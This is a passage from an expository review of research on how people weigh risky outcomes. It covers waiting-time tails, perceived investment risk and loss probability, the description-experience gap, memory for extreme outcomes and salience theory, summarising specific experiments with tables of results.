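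Kagan and colleagues chose their better-fitting model after what they call extensive exploration, and they report no test of it on new data. Moving its cut-off from the 80th percentile to the 70th raises the AIC to 6241, which is worse than the four-moment model's. The next table shows the shares that the two sets of coefficients imply for four of the pairs, ignoring the constants and differences between people.

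| Preference | Observed | Tail model | Four-moment model |
|---|---|---|---|
| L over T | 84% | 71% | 67% |
| Long tail, second pair | 82% | 71% | 81% |
| Long tail, third pair | 76% | 80% | 66% |
| Usually 7 minutes over usually 11 | 61% | 41% | 61% |

The tail model performs best over the whole data set, but it does not clearly outperform the other models on these choices, and it predicts the wrong majority choice in the last row. The four-moment model does fairly well here, but only by treating kurtosis and right skew as attractive.

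The coefficient's sign has some practical importance for queue design. In a simulation, Kagan and colleagues compared one shared queue for several servers with a separate queue for each. When customers cared only about the mean wait, the shared queue produced more welfare in every scenario with traffic at or below capacity. Under the tail model, separate queues did better in 30% of those scenarios. They attribute this partly to the long tails that separate queues produce, which do not reduce welfare and may increase it when the coefficient is positive.

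### Known tails against unknown ones

In Study 2C, 158 people chose between a wait with stated probabilities and one for which they knew only the average and the possible lengths. When the wait with stated probabilities had a long tail, between 81% and 94% preferred it, but when it had a thick tail, between 57% and 65% preferred the other wait.

Most people dislike unknown probabilities, so choosing them to avoid a thick tail suggests a real aversion to such tails. The preference was much weaker than in Study 2B (76% to 84%), perhaps because the dislike of unknown probabilities partly offset it. It also disappeared when the description was less complete. When participants learned only that the partly known option had a 20% chance of lasting exactly 15 minutes, its maximum, just 43% preferred the unknown wait. When the same 20% covered 11 to 15 minutes, 88% chose the partly known option.

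### Which end people ask to see

People may look at the worst outcomes first without giving them more weight afterwards. Study 3 has evidence on both steps. Its 319 participants faced waits of unknown distribution and ranked how much they wanted to learn the probability of a short, a middling and a long wait. They had a 75% chance of seeing their first choice and a 50% chance of seeing their second. Overall, 78% ranked the long waits above the middling ones, and 68% ranked them above the short ones.

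Their use of the information was less lopsided. The prices people charged rose with the probability of a long wait and fell with the probability of a short one, and the two responses did not differ significantly in size. People also did not react more strongly to the facts they had ranked higher. The later analysis does not support the 2024 draft's description of people as most responsive to information about long waits.

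Good news even moved prices more than bad news. Compared with knowing only the shortest and longest possible times, learning that short waits were likely cut the price by 16 to 18 cents, while learning that long waits were likely raised it by only 4 to 8 cents. One explanation is that people had already assumed fairly long waits, so the bad news changed their expectations less.

Fréchette, Schotter and Trevino (2016) studied the same question earlier, using money, in *Personality, Information Acquisition and Choice under Uncertainty*. They had 42 students at New York University choose between pairs of lotteries, all with a mean payoff of 10 and a range of payoffs between −5 and 25. The students did not see the probabilities. They ranked three things they could learn about each pair: the chance of a payoff of 4 or less, of 8 to 12, and of 16 or more.

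Half of the 42 students asked for the bottom first, 26% for the middle and 24% for the top, but 15 students ranked the bottom last. Overall, 24 students (57%) ranked the bottom above the middle, and 24 ranked it above the top. For waiting times, the shares were 78% and 68%. Interest in the worst end seems weaker for money, but with only 42 students, the difference could be due to chance.

The students' choices varied with what they saw. Those who learned only about the top took the riskier lottery 81% of the time, against 39% for those who learned only about the bottom and 18% for those who learned only about the middle. A separate group who saw all the probabilities took it 38% of the time, about as often as those who learned only about the bottom. We can't attribute these gaps to the information alone, because a student who learned one fact always learned the one they had ranked first.

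### Last in line

Kagan and colleagues suggest, as a post hoc explanation, that thick tails may provoke something like the fear of being last. Buell studied that fear by observing customers in a grocery store and running four online studies with virtual queues. Some people at the back of the queue made themselves worse off by switching queues, which lengthened their wait, or by leaving when they had the most to gain from staying.

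Part of the explanation was that people with nobody behind them feel less sure that waiting is worthwhile. The effect of being last on switching and giving up disappeared when people couldn't see that they were last. Participants in Study 2B had no queue to look at and nobody to compare themselves with, so this effect is a poor explanation for the choice of L over T.

Being last can make people take more risks, although fear of a lottery's worst outcome would normally make them more cautious. In *Last-place Aversion*, Kuziemko, Buell and colleagues (2011) found that people randomly placed last in a money game accepted gambles that might lift them out of last place, while people at other ranks rejected the same gambles.

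### From minutes to money

If these preferences carried over directly to money, they would conflict with the experiments on prudence, because most people accepted L even though it is more skewed towards its bad end than T.

Losses of money may be the better comparison, since a wait takes something away. Bleichrodt and van Bruggen's participants often risked the largest loss if that option usually cost them less, which looks a lot like choosing L. But the match is only partial, because the same people tended to avoid kurtosis in losses, whereas participants in Study 2A tended to accept it in waits. Ebert and Wiesen's students offer another partial parallel, because they charged no more for a 10% chance of a very low payoff than for a 25% chance of a moderately low one.

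Kagan and colleagues did not run their pairs with money, so we don't know whether 84% would also choose L if its minutes were dollars to pay. They doubt that the standard explanations for money gambles carry over neatly to waiting. The stakes were also low, so the result may not apply to larger risks. The longest wait in Study 2B was 25 minutes, only eight more than the longest in T, and participants could walk away and lose $6. People have no such way out of a house fire or a market crash. Those who aren't bothered by a 1% chance of a 25-minute wait might still insure against a 1% chance of ruin.

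## Surveys of what people call risky

Experimenters can't make volunteers risk most of their savings, but they can survey people about investments that might lose that much. Respondents usually see one investment at a time and say how risky it seems, so these surveys record judgements about risk rather than choices.

Holzmeister, Huber and colleagues (2020), in *What Drives Risk Perception?*, surveyed 2,213 people who work in finance or insurance and 4,559 who don't, across nine countries. Each person saw nine histograms of annual returns, one per investment, in random order. The researchers told them that all nine investments had an average return of 6%. The standard deviation was 16% or 32%, the skewness −1, 0 or +1, and the kurtosis 3 or 10.8. The researchers left out the three combinations of high standard deviation and high kurtosis because the shapes looked artificial. Participants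 rated on seven-point scales how risky each investment seemed and how likely they would be to invest in it, with no money depending on their answers.

### Which moments changed the ratings

The table shows how many points the average rating moved after a change to one feature of a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 16%.

| Change | Risk, professionals | Risk, laypeople | Willingness to invest, professionals | Willingness to invest, laypeople |
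|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation doubled | +0.04 | −0.02 | −0.35 | −0.26 |
| Left skew | −0.26 | −0.23 | +0.42 | +0.36 |
| Right skew | +0.42 | +0.35 | −0.40 | −0.34 |
| High kurtosis | −0.04 | −0.05 | +0.20 | +0.17 |

Skewness was the only moment with a statistically significant effect on the risk ratings. Doubling the standard deviation, the usual measure of risk in finance, had almost no effect on the ratings, even among professionals. It did make people less willing to invest, and all the effects on willingness in the table were significant. The two groups gave similar answers, and the results varied little between countries.

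Surprisingly, people rated right-skewed returns as riskier and left-skewed returns as safer, although left skew puts the long tail on the side of the losses. The regression results clearly show that people were also more willing to invest in the left-skewed investments, though one sentence in the paper states this effect backwards.

These effects are modest on a seven-point scale. Among professionals, the moments account for only about 5% of the variation in individual risk ratings, even after adjusting for some people's tendency to give consistently higher ratings.

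### The safer-looking investment had the worse tail

Two of the nine histograms show fairly clearly why this result occurred. Both have a standard deviation of 32% and a kurtosis of 3, and they are mirror images of each other. Holzmeister and colleagues drew the returns from Pearson distributions, whose first four moments determine their whole shape, so their other properties can be calculated. The figures for returns below are approximate, because each histogram showed a sample of 200 draws. The last two rows give the professionals' ratings relative to each person's own average.

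| | Left-skewed | Right-skewed |
|---|---|---|
| Range of returns | −90% to +38% | −26% to about +100% |
| Chance of a loss | 34% | 55% |
| Chance of losing more than half | 8% | 0% |
| Average of the worst 10% | −62% | −26% |
| Risk rating | −0.26 | +0.48 |
| Willingness to invest | +0.24 | −0.64 |

The left-skewed investment can lose nearly everything, and its worst tenth of returns is far worse than the other investment's. But it makes money about two years in three, while the other loses money more often than not. Participants rated the left-skewed investment as safer by about three quarters of a point.

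So the ratings suggest that people dislike *likely* losses fairly strongly, and are not evidence that they fear the extreme tail. Someone with logarithmic utility of the final amount would value $1,000 in the right-skewed investment at a sure $1,018 and $1,000 in the left-skewed one at $988. The participants leaned toward the left-skewed one, so the rare large losses counted for less in their answers than this ordinary utility curve implies.

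In the experiments on prudence, participants showed the opposite preference, for right skew. But most of the lotteries offered only gains, so skewness could not change the chance of a loss.

Loss probability also explains why right skew moved the ratings more than left skew did. With a standard deviation of 16%, the chance of a loss is about 35% for the bell curve. Right skew raises it to 49%, while left skew lowers it only to 30%.

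When kurtosis was high, skewness no longer had a significant effect on the risk ratings. Holzmeister and colleagues also attribute this to the probability of a loss, which higher kurtosis tends to reduce. The left-skewed investment with high kurtosis combines two features that should alarm anyone who worries about disasters, but the professionals rated it almost exactly as risky as the investment with bell-curve returns and the same standard deviation.

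### Loss probability as a measure of risk

Holzmeister and colleagues then compared nine measures that each summarize a distribution in one number, including the expected loss, the maximum loss, value at risk and the value that prospect theory assigns. The probability of a loss was the best predictor by a wide margin, explaining 85% of the variation in professionals' average risk ratings and 79% in laypeople's. It also explained 98% of the variation in professionals' average willingness to invest and 97% in laypeople's. Skewness added no significant explanatory power once the researchers controlled for loss probability.

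Those percentages describe nine averages, not thousands of individual answers, and the comparison was exploratory. The authors interpret the result as evidence of loss aversion. But loss aversion usually depends on the size of a loss as well as on whether an outcome is a loss, and the version of prospect theory they tested, which includes loss aversion, explained little.

They also recommend a "risk facts label" for financial products that would show variance, skewness and, most importantly, loss probability. A label with loss probability alone would make the investment that can lose 90% look safer than the one that can lose 26%.

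With nine distributions it is hard to tell a dislike of right skew from a dislike of likely losses. Huber, Palan and Zeisberger (2017), in *Does Investor Risk Perception Drive Asset Prices in Markets?*, used a more varied set. They had 96 students in Innsbruck rate eight assets and then trade them in groups of eight. At the end of each trading period the experimenters bought every asset back for 100 "taler" plus or minus a random return, which came to about 108 on average. These are six of the assets:

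| Chance of a loss | Worst return | Skewness | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −5% | +1.29 | 100 |
| 50% | −6% | +1.28 | 101 |
| 37% | −36% | 0.00 | 105 |
| 28% | −85% | −0.99 | 111 |
| 20% | −35% | −1.26 | 110 |
| 0% | 0% | +3.27 | 119 |

Loss probability explained 96% of the variation in the eight average risk ratings, and the ratings in turn explained 94% of the variation in average prices. The asset that never made a loss had the strongest right skew but sold for the highest price, so people do not object to right skew itself. Traders also paid more for the asset that could lose 85% than for the one that could lose 5%. But prices varied a lot between markets, and few of the differences between individual assets were significant.

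The trading suggests that people were responding to the minus signs on the chart rather than to the prospect of losing money. The chart showed returns relative to 100, so anyone who bought the "no loss" asset at its average price of 119 lost money about 80% of the time. Huber and colleagues conclude that most traders either overlooked this or accepted it.

### Testing loss probability with paid choices

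In *Do people care about loss probabilities?*, Zeisberger (2022) tested the idea with choices instead of ratings. He gave 141 students €50 each and offered them three pairs of lotteries, each with four equally likely outcomes. One student in 20 received real money based on one of their decisions.

| Chance of a loss | First option (€) | Second option (€) | Chose first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% against 75% | −45, +0.50, +1, +52 | −40, −1, −0.50, +56 | 69% |
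| 75% in both | −45, −1, −0.50, +52 | −40, −2, −6, +56 | 42% |
| 25% in both | −45, +2, +6, +52 | −40, +0.50, +1, +56 | 51% |

The second option always has the higher mean and the milder worst outcome. The first option was clearly more popular in the first pair than in the other two, even though its mean falls short by €1.50 there and by only about €0.63 in the others. This is apparently because its two middle outcomes in the first pair are tiny gains instead of tiny losses.

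In a separate experiment, each of 74 students saw just one lottery, with its odds stated, and decided in each of 25 rounds how much to invest in it. Over the last ten rounds, students invested an average of 68% of their money if their lottery lost a quarter of the time, but 39% if it lost three quarters of the time. The lottery that lost more often had a higher average return (1.63% a round against 0.38%) and a smaller worst loss.

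Prospect theory with its usual parameters predicts the opposite choice in the first pair. Under the theory, a loss of 50 cents is nearly harmless, so changing the sign of such a small outcome should hardly matter. Zeisberger prefers a model by Diecidue and Van de Ven, which adds up the value of each outcome times its probability, subtracts a penalty proportional to the overall chance of a loss, and adds a bonus for the chance of a gain.

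His findings contradict the smooth utility curves usually used in expected utility, but he presents them as contradicting the theory itself. Expected utility can fit them with a curve that drops abruptly at zero, which is equivalent to a fixed penalty for any loss. If utility is otherwise linear, a penalty of more than €3 would lead a person to choose the first option in the first pair and the second option in the other two. That person is strongly averse to likely losses without overweighting any outcome.

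However, Zeisberger cites a 2015 study by Diecidue and co-authors that found no aversion to loss probability when people stated the sure amount they considered as good as a lottery.

### Does the size of the loss matter too?

Earlier researchers mostly agreed that variance is a poor measure of perceived risk, but not on what should replace it. Many of the measures they proposed are lower partial moments, which raise each shortfall below some target to a power and average the results over all cases. A power of 0 counts every shortfall equally, which gives the probability of loss. A power of 1 gives the expected loss, and a power of 2 gives semi-variance, which puts more weight on large losses.

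Unser (2000), in *Lower partial moments as measures of perceived risk*, showed people possible future prices of various stocks. According to Huber and colleagues' summary, people judged risk mainly by how long the price stayed below its current level, and volatility played only a minor part. This fits well with the later work on loss probability.

Veld and Veld-Merkoulova (2006), in *The Risk Preferences of Individual Investors*, reached a different answer. They put hypothetical choices to 2,226 members of a Dutch household panel. One question concerned two funds in which to invest €1,000:

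- Fund A pays €200 with probability 0.1 and €1,200 with probability 0.9.
- Fund B pays €920 with probability 0.4 and €1,220 with probability 0.6.

Both funds pay €1,100 on average. Fund A has the lower chance of a loss, but Fund B is less risky by variance, semi-variance and expected loss. Three more questions singled out the other measures in the same way. Most people's answers did not follow any single measure. Among those whose answers did, 48% followed semi-variance, 20% loss probability, 18% variance and 14% expected loss.

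When Veld and Veld-Merkoulova multiplied all the amounts by 20, investors favored the counterpart of Fund B, which had a 40% chance of losing €1,600, over a fund with a 10% chance of losing €16,000. At these stakes, the size of the possible loss outweighed its low probability. This is the clearest sign in the surveys that extreme losses matter to people.

It is hard to say why the studies disagree. The Dutch panel read two payoffs and two probabilities, which made an 80% loss easy to notice. Holzmeister and colleagues used a left-skewed histogram that spread the large losses over many short bars, so it may have looked less alarming than it was. Presentation does matter. Borsboom and Zeisberger (2020) found in *What makes an investment risky?* that people can judge price charts very differently even when the returns and volatility are identical.

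Perceived risk also depends on the target that people compare returns with. When asked directly, 59% of the Dutch investors named their original investment as their most important benchmark and 7% named the market return. But their choices in the €1,000 questions implied that 40% used the market return and 29% the original investment. For someone who compares returns with the market's 10%, a gain of 4% is a shortfall, but a "probability of loss" measured from zero does not count it.

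### Ratings and choices

A choice depends on how risky the options seem, how much the person minds risk and how attractive the rewards are. Risk ratings can separate the first of these from the other two. Weber and Milliman (1997), in *Perceived risk attitudes*, found that investors picked different stocks when they were losing money than when they were making it. Their risk ratings of the same stocks also changed, but most investors' attitude to the risk they perceived stayed the same. Without the ratings, the different choices would have suggested a change in attitude to risk.

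The effect of standard deviation in the nine-country survey is another case, which Holzmeister and colleagues illustrate with two assets. One loses $5 a quarter of the time and otherwise gains $10, while the other loses $8 a quarter of the time and otherwise gains $11. Their means and chances of loss are equal, so a person who equates risk with the probability of loss will call them equally risky. The same person may still refuse the second asset because they dislike the larger loss more than they like the extra dollar of gain. An economist who saw only the refusal couldn't tell whether the person thought the second asset was riskier or just liked its payoffs less.

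The ratings in this example also don't show which investment people would choose. "Risky" may just be the word people use for investments that often lose money. Brachinger and Weber point out in *Risk as a primitive* that a person's ranking of options by risk need not be related in any simple way to their ranking by preference. Someone could rate the investment with a 55% chance of loss as riskier and still refuse to put a pension into the one that can lose 90%. Only a choice makes people weigh a likely small loss against an unlikely ruinous one. The willingness-to-invest scale is a weak substitute because participants' answers had no consequences for them.

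## Choices learned from experience

In nearly all the studies described so far, participants read the possible outcomes and their probabilities or saw them on a chart. People deciding whether to back up a hard drive or cross a busy road have no such summary, so they go by what happened on earlier occasions. When people choose this way, they treat rare outcomes quite differently than when they are given the probabilities.

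Researchers study such choices with two designs. In the sampling design, each lottery is a button on a screen. Participants press the buttons for free, as often as they like, to see the outcomes, and then make one choice for real money. In the feedback design, every press is a choice with a payoff, and people learn from those payoffs.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) used the sampling design with students at the Technion in Haifa. Fifty students learned the odds by sampling, and another 50 read them. Each student saw three of six pairs of lotteries, and each point was worth 2 cents. The table shows how many chose the lottery with the rare outcome.

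| Lottery with the rare outcome | Alternative | Chose it after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of 0, otherwise 4 | 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of −32, otherwise 0 | −3 for sure | 36% | 72% |
| 20% chance of 0, otherwise −4 | −3 for sure | 72% | 44% |
| 20% chance of 4, otherwise 0 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of 32, otherwise 0 | 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
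| 2.5% chance of 32, otherwise 0 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |

In the first two rows the rare outcome is the worst one, and students who had sampled were at least twice as willing to risk it. In the other rows the rare outcome is the best one, and they were less willing to bet on it. Every difference except the fourth row's was statistically significant. Psychologists call this pattern the description-experience gap. People choose as if they give too much weight to rare outcomes they read about and too little to rare outcomes they learn about from experience.

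### How a small sample hides a disaster

The median student drew only 15 times per pair, or about seven times from each lottery. A sample this small matters when, for example, an option gains $10 with probability 0.95 and loses $200 with probability 0.05. That option loses 50 cents on average, so someone who cares only about the mean should refuse it.

The chance that seven draws include no loss is 0.95⁷, or 70%, so seven people in ten will see only $10 gains and accept. Another 26% will see the loss once. To them it seems to happen one time in seven, almost three times its true rate, and the option seems to lose an average of $20 a draw. The remaining 4% see it more than once. The observed frequency still averages 5% across everyone, but most people underestimate how often the loss happens, while a minority badly overestimate it. It takes 14 draws to have a better than even chance of seeing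 the loss, and 59 to have a 95% chance.

Everyone in this example weighs each outcome by how often they saw it, without distorting any probability. But an economist who knew the true odds and saw most people accept would infer a decision weight below 0.05. In this literature, "underweighting" describes people's choices, and it can arise from the outcomes they happened to see, before they weigh them.

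Much of the gap that Hertwig and colleagues found seems to come from sampling. On average across the six problems, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the pair with the 10% chance of −32, all 12 students who saw the loss less than 10% of the time took the risk, compared with 6 of the other 13 (46%). That is close to the 36% who took the risk after reading the odds. But anyone who saw the loss once in fewer than ten draws had seen it more than 10% of the time, so this group should have been more cautious than the people who read the odds, and it wasn't. A group of 13 is too small to support a firm conclusion about this.

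People may also underweight rare outcomes because they rely more on recent draws. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%. A rare outcome is unlikely to be among the last few draws, so recency could produce underweighting even in someone who had sampled a great deal. *Decomposing Intolerance of Uncertainty* cites a recent meta-analysis which found that the gap persists even when the experienced probabilities match the described ones, so unlucky samples can't fully explain it.

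### Prudence in learned choices

If people often miss the bad tail, they should also be less prudent. Becker, Ert and colleagues tested this in *Experiencing risk* (2021) by measuring risk aversion, prudence and temperance with lotteries that people either read about or learned by sampling. Prudence was widespread when people read the odds, as in earlier experiments, but there was no evidence of it when they learned by experience. Choices from experience depended strongly on the average of the sampled outcomes, and skewness mattered less than when people read the odds.

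Choosing the lottery with the higher sampled average could hide a person's prudence. Lotteries A and B have the same mean, but someone who draws seven times from each has a 48% chance of never seeing A's rare $10 and the same chance of never seeing B's rare $82. A's sample will have the higher average 58% of the time, so a person who picks the higher average will choose A, the imprudent option, more often than B. This could cancel a moderate preference for B.

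In *The Experience-Experience Gap* (2025), participants favored right-skewed payoffs over left-skewed ones in a task that helped them learn the whole distribution. When they instead learned from the results of one choice after another, the preference disappeared from their predictions of how happy they would be and reversed in their choices. The comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that the preference depends on how well people learn the tails of the distribution, and that learning from experience does not in itself remove it.

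### The best and worst outcomes stand out

A group of psychologists in Alberta accidentally found a second difference between described and learned choices, one unrelated to rarity. They had repeatedly failed to show in pigeons the familiar human tendency to gamble more over losses than over gains. When they gave people the procedure they had designed for the pigeons, people did not show the tendency either.

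In *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (Ludvig and Spetch, 2011), participants chose between 20 points for sure and an even chance of 40 or nothing, or between the equivalent losses. They gambled more over losses than over gains when they read the odds, but the same people did the reverse when they learned the odds by clicking on coloured doors.

Ludvig, Madan and Spetch (2014) proposed the extreme-outcome rule as an explanation, under which people give extra weight to the best and worst outcomes they have met in a given setting. *Living near the edge* (Ludvig, Madan and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that shows the effect clearly. One door always gave 25 points and another gave 5 or 45 with equal probability. A third always gave 75 and a fourth gave 55 or 95. Over 288 trials, participants chose between doors and saw the result of each choice. Some trials offered only one door, so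 that nobody could avoid a door after an unlucky start. Other participants did the same task with losses. Afterwards, both groups estimated how often each door had led to each outcome.

| Risky door | Chose it over the sure amount | Outcome judged too frequent | Excess over the door's other outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 45 | 24% | 5, the worst | 37 points |
| 55 or 95 | 53% | 95, the best | 12 points |
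| −95 or −55 | 35% | −95, the worst | 29 points |
| −45 or −5 | 53% | −5, the best | 13 points |

The researchers also asked which number first came to mind for each door. For the 5-or-45 door, the reported statistics imply that 45 of the 50 people who named one of its two payoffs said 5. For the 55-or-95 door, 36 of 46 said 95.

These memories fit the choices rather well. If the judged frequencies of 5 and 45 add up to 100%, a gap of 37 percentage points means they were about 69% and 31%. The door would then be worth 17.5 points on average instead of 25. By the same arithmetic, the 55-or-95 door would be worth about 77 instead of 75. People who believed these frequencies would avoid the first gamble and be mildly drawn to the second. People who thought the worst outcome had come up more often also gambled less on the door that led to it, even after allowing for how often they had actually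 seen it.

Expected utility can also explain the gains in the table, since a person with logarithmic utility would mind the gamble between 5 and 45 more than the one between 55 and 95. The 2014 experiments, which Madan (2014) reprints in his doctoral thesis, provide better evidence because they kept the gamble fixed and changed the other options. In one of them, people chose between a sure 20 points and an even chance of 40 or 0 while the other doors paid up to 80, so 0 was the worst outcome in the game. They gambled much less than people who faced the same choice among doors that led to losses. Likewise, people took a gamble between −40 and 0 more readily when other doors could lead to a loss of 80. A utility curve over the payoffs can't explain why people chose differently when the choice was the same.

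The worst outcome probably gets more extra weight than the best. When a single door could lead to either the best or the worst outcome, people were slightly averse to it, although mildly concave utility could also produce that result. The memory results are stronger evidence. In *Comparative inspiration*, Madan, Ludvig and Spetch (2018) reviewed 15 of their group's experiments, with over 1,300 participants, and found a consistently larger memory bias for low outcomes than for high ones. People were also strongly averse to gambles that included the worst outcome, but close to indifferent about those that included the best.

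The link between memory and choice may be causal. In one experiment in the review, pictures that reminded participants of past wins made them more likely to gamble. In the preregistered experiment in *People Consistently Overweight Extreme Outcomes in Risky Choices, Even after Long Delays*, participants still overweighted extreme outcomes with gaps of up to a week between learning and choosing.

But the effect depends on low and high payoffs alternating within one session, and it is smaller when the session mixes gains with losses. Konstantinidis, Taylor and Newell (2017), in *Magnitude and incentives*, tested it independently and found that it shrank as payoffs grew. When the largest payoff was 4 points, people gambled 9 percentage points more over gains than over losses. The difference fell to 6 percentage points when the largest payoff was 40, 3 when it was 400, and −2 when it was 4,000.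 This makes the rule harder to apply to real disasters, where the numbers are usually large.

### Pigeons

In *Reward context determines risky choice in pigeons and humans*, Ludvig, Madan and colleagues (2014) let six pigeons choose between one guaranteed cup of food and an even chance of none or two. The pigeons also chose between three guaranteed cups and an even chance of two or four. Twenty-seven people made similar choices for points. Both species gambled about 35 percentage points more often when the payoffs were high.

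The resemblance between pigeons and people was partly superficial. In a follow-up, *The Power of Nothing*, Pisklak, Madan and colleagues compared games with and without a chance of getting nothing. People kept to the same pattern when the lowest payoff was above zero, but the pigeons did not. The birds seem mainly to avoid going without food, while people respond to whichever outcome is worst.

### What counts as worst depends on when people learn it

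If the worst outcome is relative to a setting, it matters which experiences define that setting. *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice* (Ludvig, McMillan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether early experiences count for more than later ones. In the first two experiments, with 382 students, some participants started with lucky or unlucky odds, then faced the reverse, and finished with even odds. By the end, the groups gambled about equally often, so early bad luck had no lasting effect on caution.

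A third experiment varied whether and when people saw extreme outcomes. Its 372 participants chose between a sure 30 points and a gamble on 20 or 40, and between a sure 70 points and a gamble on 60 or 80. An extra door paid either 5 or 95 in the first half of the session for one group and in the second half for another. For a third group, the extra door only ever paid 45 or 55. In a final test without the extra door, the group that had seen 5 and 95 early gambled 10 percentage points more on the high payoffs than on the low ones. The difference was 22 percentage points in the other two groups.

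Nearly all of that change came from the low payoffs. People who had seen the 5 early were about 12 points more willing to risk getting 20, presumably because 20 had never been their worst case. Those who saw the 5 later kept avoiding the 20. The comparison for low payoffs is reasonably clear (p = 0.007), but the overall test of differences between the groups was not significant, so the finding needs replication.

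### When the worst outcome is also rare

These two effects conflict when the outcome is a disaster, which should get too little weight because it is rare and too much because it is extreme. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023) tested the effects against each other. They gave one group of students risky options whose rare outcome was the best or worst in the game (40 or −40), and another group risky options whose rare outcome was 0, in the middle of the range. Each risky option had the same mean as its sure alternative. After every choice, participants saw the outcomes of both options. The table covers the second half of the session.

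| Risky option | Sure alternative | The rare outcome is | Chose the risky option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of −40, otherwise 0 | −4 | worse, and extreme | 79% |
| 10% chance of 0, otherwise 40 | 36 | worse, not extreme | 91% |
| 10% chance of 40, otherwise 0 | 4 | better, and extreme | 24% |
| 10% chance of 0, otherwise −40 | −36 | better, not extreme | 7% |

Rarity affected choices far more than extremity did. People gambled about 70 percentage points more often when the rare outcome was the worse one than when it was the better one. Making the rare outcome extreme reduced gambling by only 12 points when that outcome was worse and increased it by only 18 when it was better. The two biases seem to add up, but both of these smaller shifts are towards 50%, and more careless choices would also shift the results that way.

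In this experiment, participants had seen the loss of 40 several times before making the choices in the table, so ignorance of it doesn't explain why they gambled. Mason and colleagues suggest that people consult only a few memories at a time. Someone who recalls three past outcomes at random will miss a 10% event 73% of the time, and will then think the gamble carries no risk of loss. In their simulations, a model of this kind matched the pattern of choices better when extreme outcomes were slightly more likely to be recalled.

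An outcome can be the most memorable one in the game and still have too little influence on choices. This problem should be worse for rarer disasters, because people can only exaggerate the memory of something they have seen. Of the people who drew seven times from the option with a 5% chance of losing $200, 30% saw the loss, and a vivid memory of it would only strengthen their refusal. The other 70% accept the option because they never saw the loss.

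Hertwig and colleagues illustrate the gap with vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis, after which about one child in 14,000 has a seizure. Parents can read that figure on a website. Doctors know it too, but they also remember all the children they have vaccinated without incident, so they may be less worried than the parents. After 5,000 vaccinations, a doctor still has a 70% chance of never having seen a seizure.

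## Attention and fear as causes

People who learn the odds by experience tend to remember the best and worst outcomes as more frequent than they were. Attention could have a similar effect on people who read the odds, if they keep looking at an outcome that stands out and so give it more weight. Fear is another possible cause. It is easy to confuse with attention because frightening outcomes usually stand out, but a windfall can also draw attention.

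### How salience theory weights outcomes

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2010), in *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, assume that a person choosing between two lotteries compares them state by state. A state is one combination of payoffs, such as $10 from lottery A and $82 from lottery B. How much it stands out depends on its two payoffs, x and y. One formula they use is

salience = |x − y| / (|x| + |y| + θ),

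where θ is a small positive number. Salience increases with the gap between the payoffs and falls when both rise by the same amount, so $10 against $20 stands out more than $110 against $120.

The person ranks the states from most to least salient. They keep the probability of the most salient state, multiply the probability of the second by δ, the third by δ² and so on, then rescale the weights to add up to one. δ is between 0 and 1, and lower values mean that attention is more concentrated on the most salient states. Utility is linear, so someone with δ = 1 picks the option with the higher mean. Bordalo and colleagues found that a δ of about 0.7 and a θ of about 0.1 were consistent with their survey data.

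In Kahneman and Tversky's version of the Allais problem, people choose between $2,400 for sure and a gamble that pays $2,500 with probability 0.33, $2,400 with probability 0.66 and nothing with probability 0.01.

| Gamble pays | Alternative pays | Probability | Salience | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2,400 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1 |
| $2,500 | $2,400 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| $2,400 | $2,400 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.49 |

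By the true probabilities, the chance of an extra $100 adds $33 to the gamble's expected value and the risk of missing out on $2,400 subtracts $24, so the gamble has a higher mean than the sure amount. But the downside stands out more, so the multiplier shrinks the $33 to $23.10. That is less than $24, so the person takes the sure amount.

Removing a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options leaves the gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500 and the alternative with a 34% chance of $2,400. If the person treats the two options as independent, there are four states.

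| Gamble pays | Alternative pays | Probability | Salience | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | $0 | 0.218 | 1.00 | 1 |
| $0 | $2,400 | 0.228 | 1.00 | 0.7 |
| $2,500 | $2,400 | 0.112 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| $0 | $0 | 0.442 | 0 | 0.34 |

Here the gamble's upside stands out. The state in which only the gamble wins counts for $545 in its favor, and the state in which only the alternative wins counts for $383 against it, so the person gambles. Most people in experiments make the same pair of choices.

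The second table also shows a weakness of ranking states by salience. The top two states differ in salience by less than two millionths, yet one of them loses 30% of its weight. Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that ranking causes such jumps, and suggest a version in which the weights change smoothly with salience. With δ = 0.7, this version predicts the same two choices.

The theory does not single out the worst outcome. If A and B are independent, their most salient state is the 1-in-100 case in which A pays $10 and B pays $82. The theory gives this state extra weight because of the contrast between the two payoffs, so it makes no sense to ask whether someone who picks B is avoiding the $10 or chasing the $82. A disaster that would be equally bad under both options has a salience of zero, and the theory reduces its weight.

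To test the theory, Bordalo and colleagues surveyed people about hypothetical choices between a sure amount and a gamble with the same mean. The gamble's worse outcome was always $20 less than the sure amount, and the possible gain was larger when it was less likely. The table covers some of the 35 choices and shows how many people gambled in each.

| Sure amount | 1% chance of gain | 5% | 20% | 50% | 67% |
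|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 15% | 20% | 12% | 25% | 15% |
| $100 | 58% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 13% |
| $2,100 | 83% | 65% | 48% | 38% | 21% |

When the sure amount is $20, losing leaves a person with nothing, so the loss stands out whatever the odds. When it is $2,100, the loss is trivial and an unlikely gain stands out. The results fit this explanation fairly well, and concave utility can't explain why most people accepted some gambles that didn't raise the mean. But the chance of a loss was never below a third, so the survey is evidence about rare windfalls, not rare disasters.

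### Changing the contrast but not the lotteries

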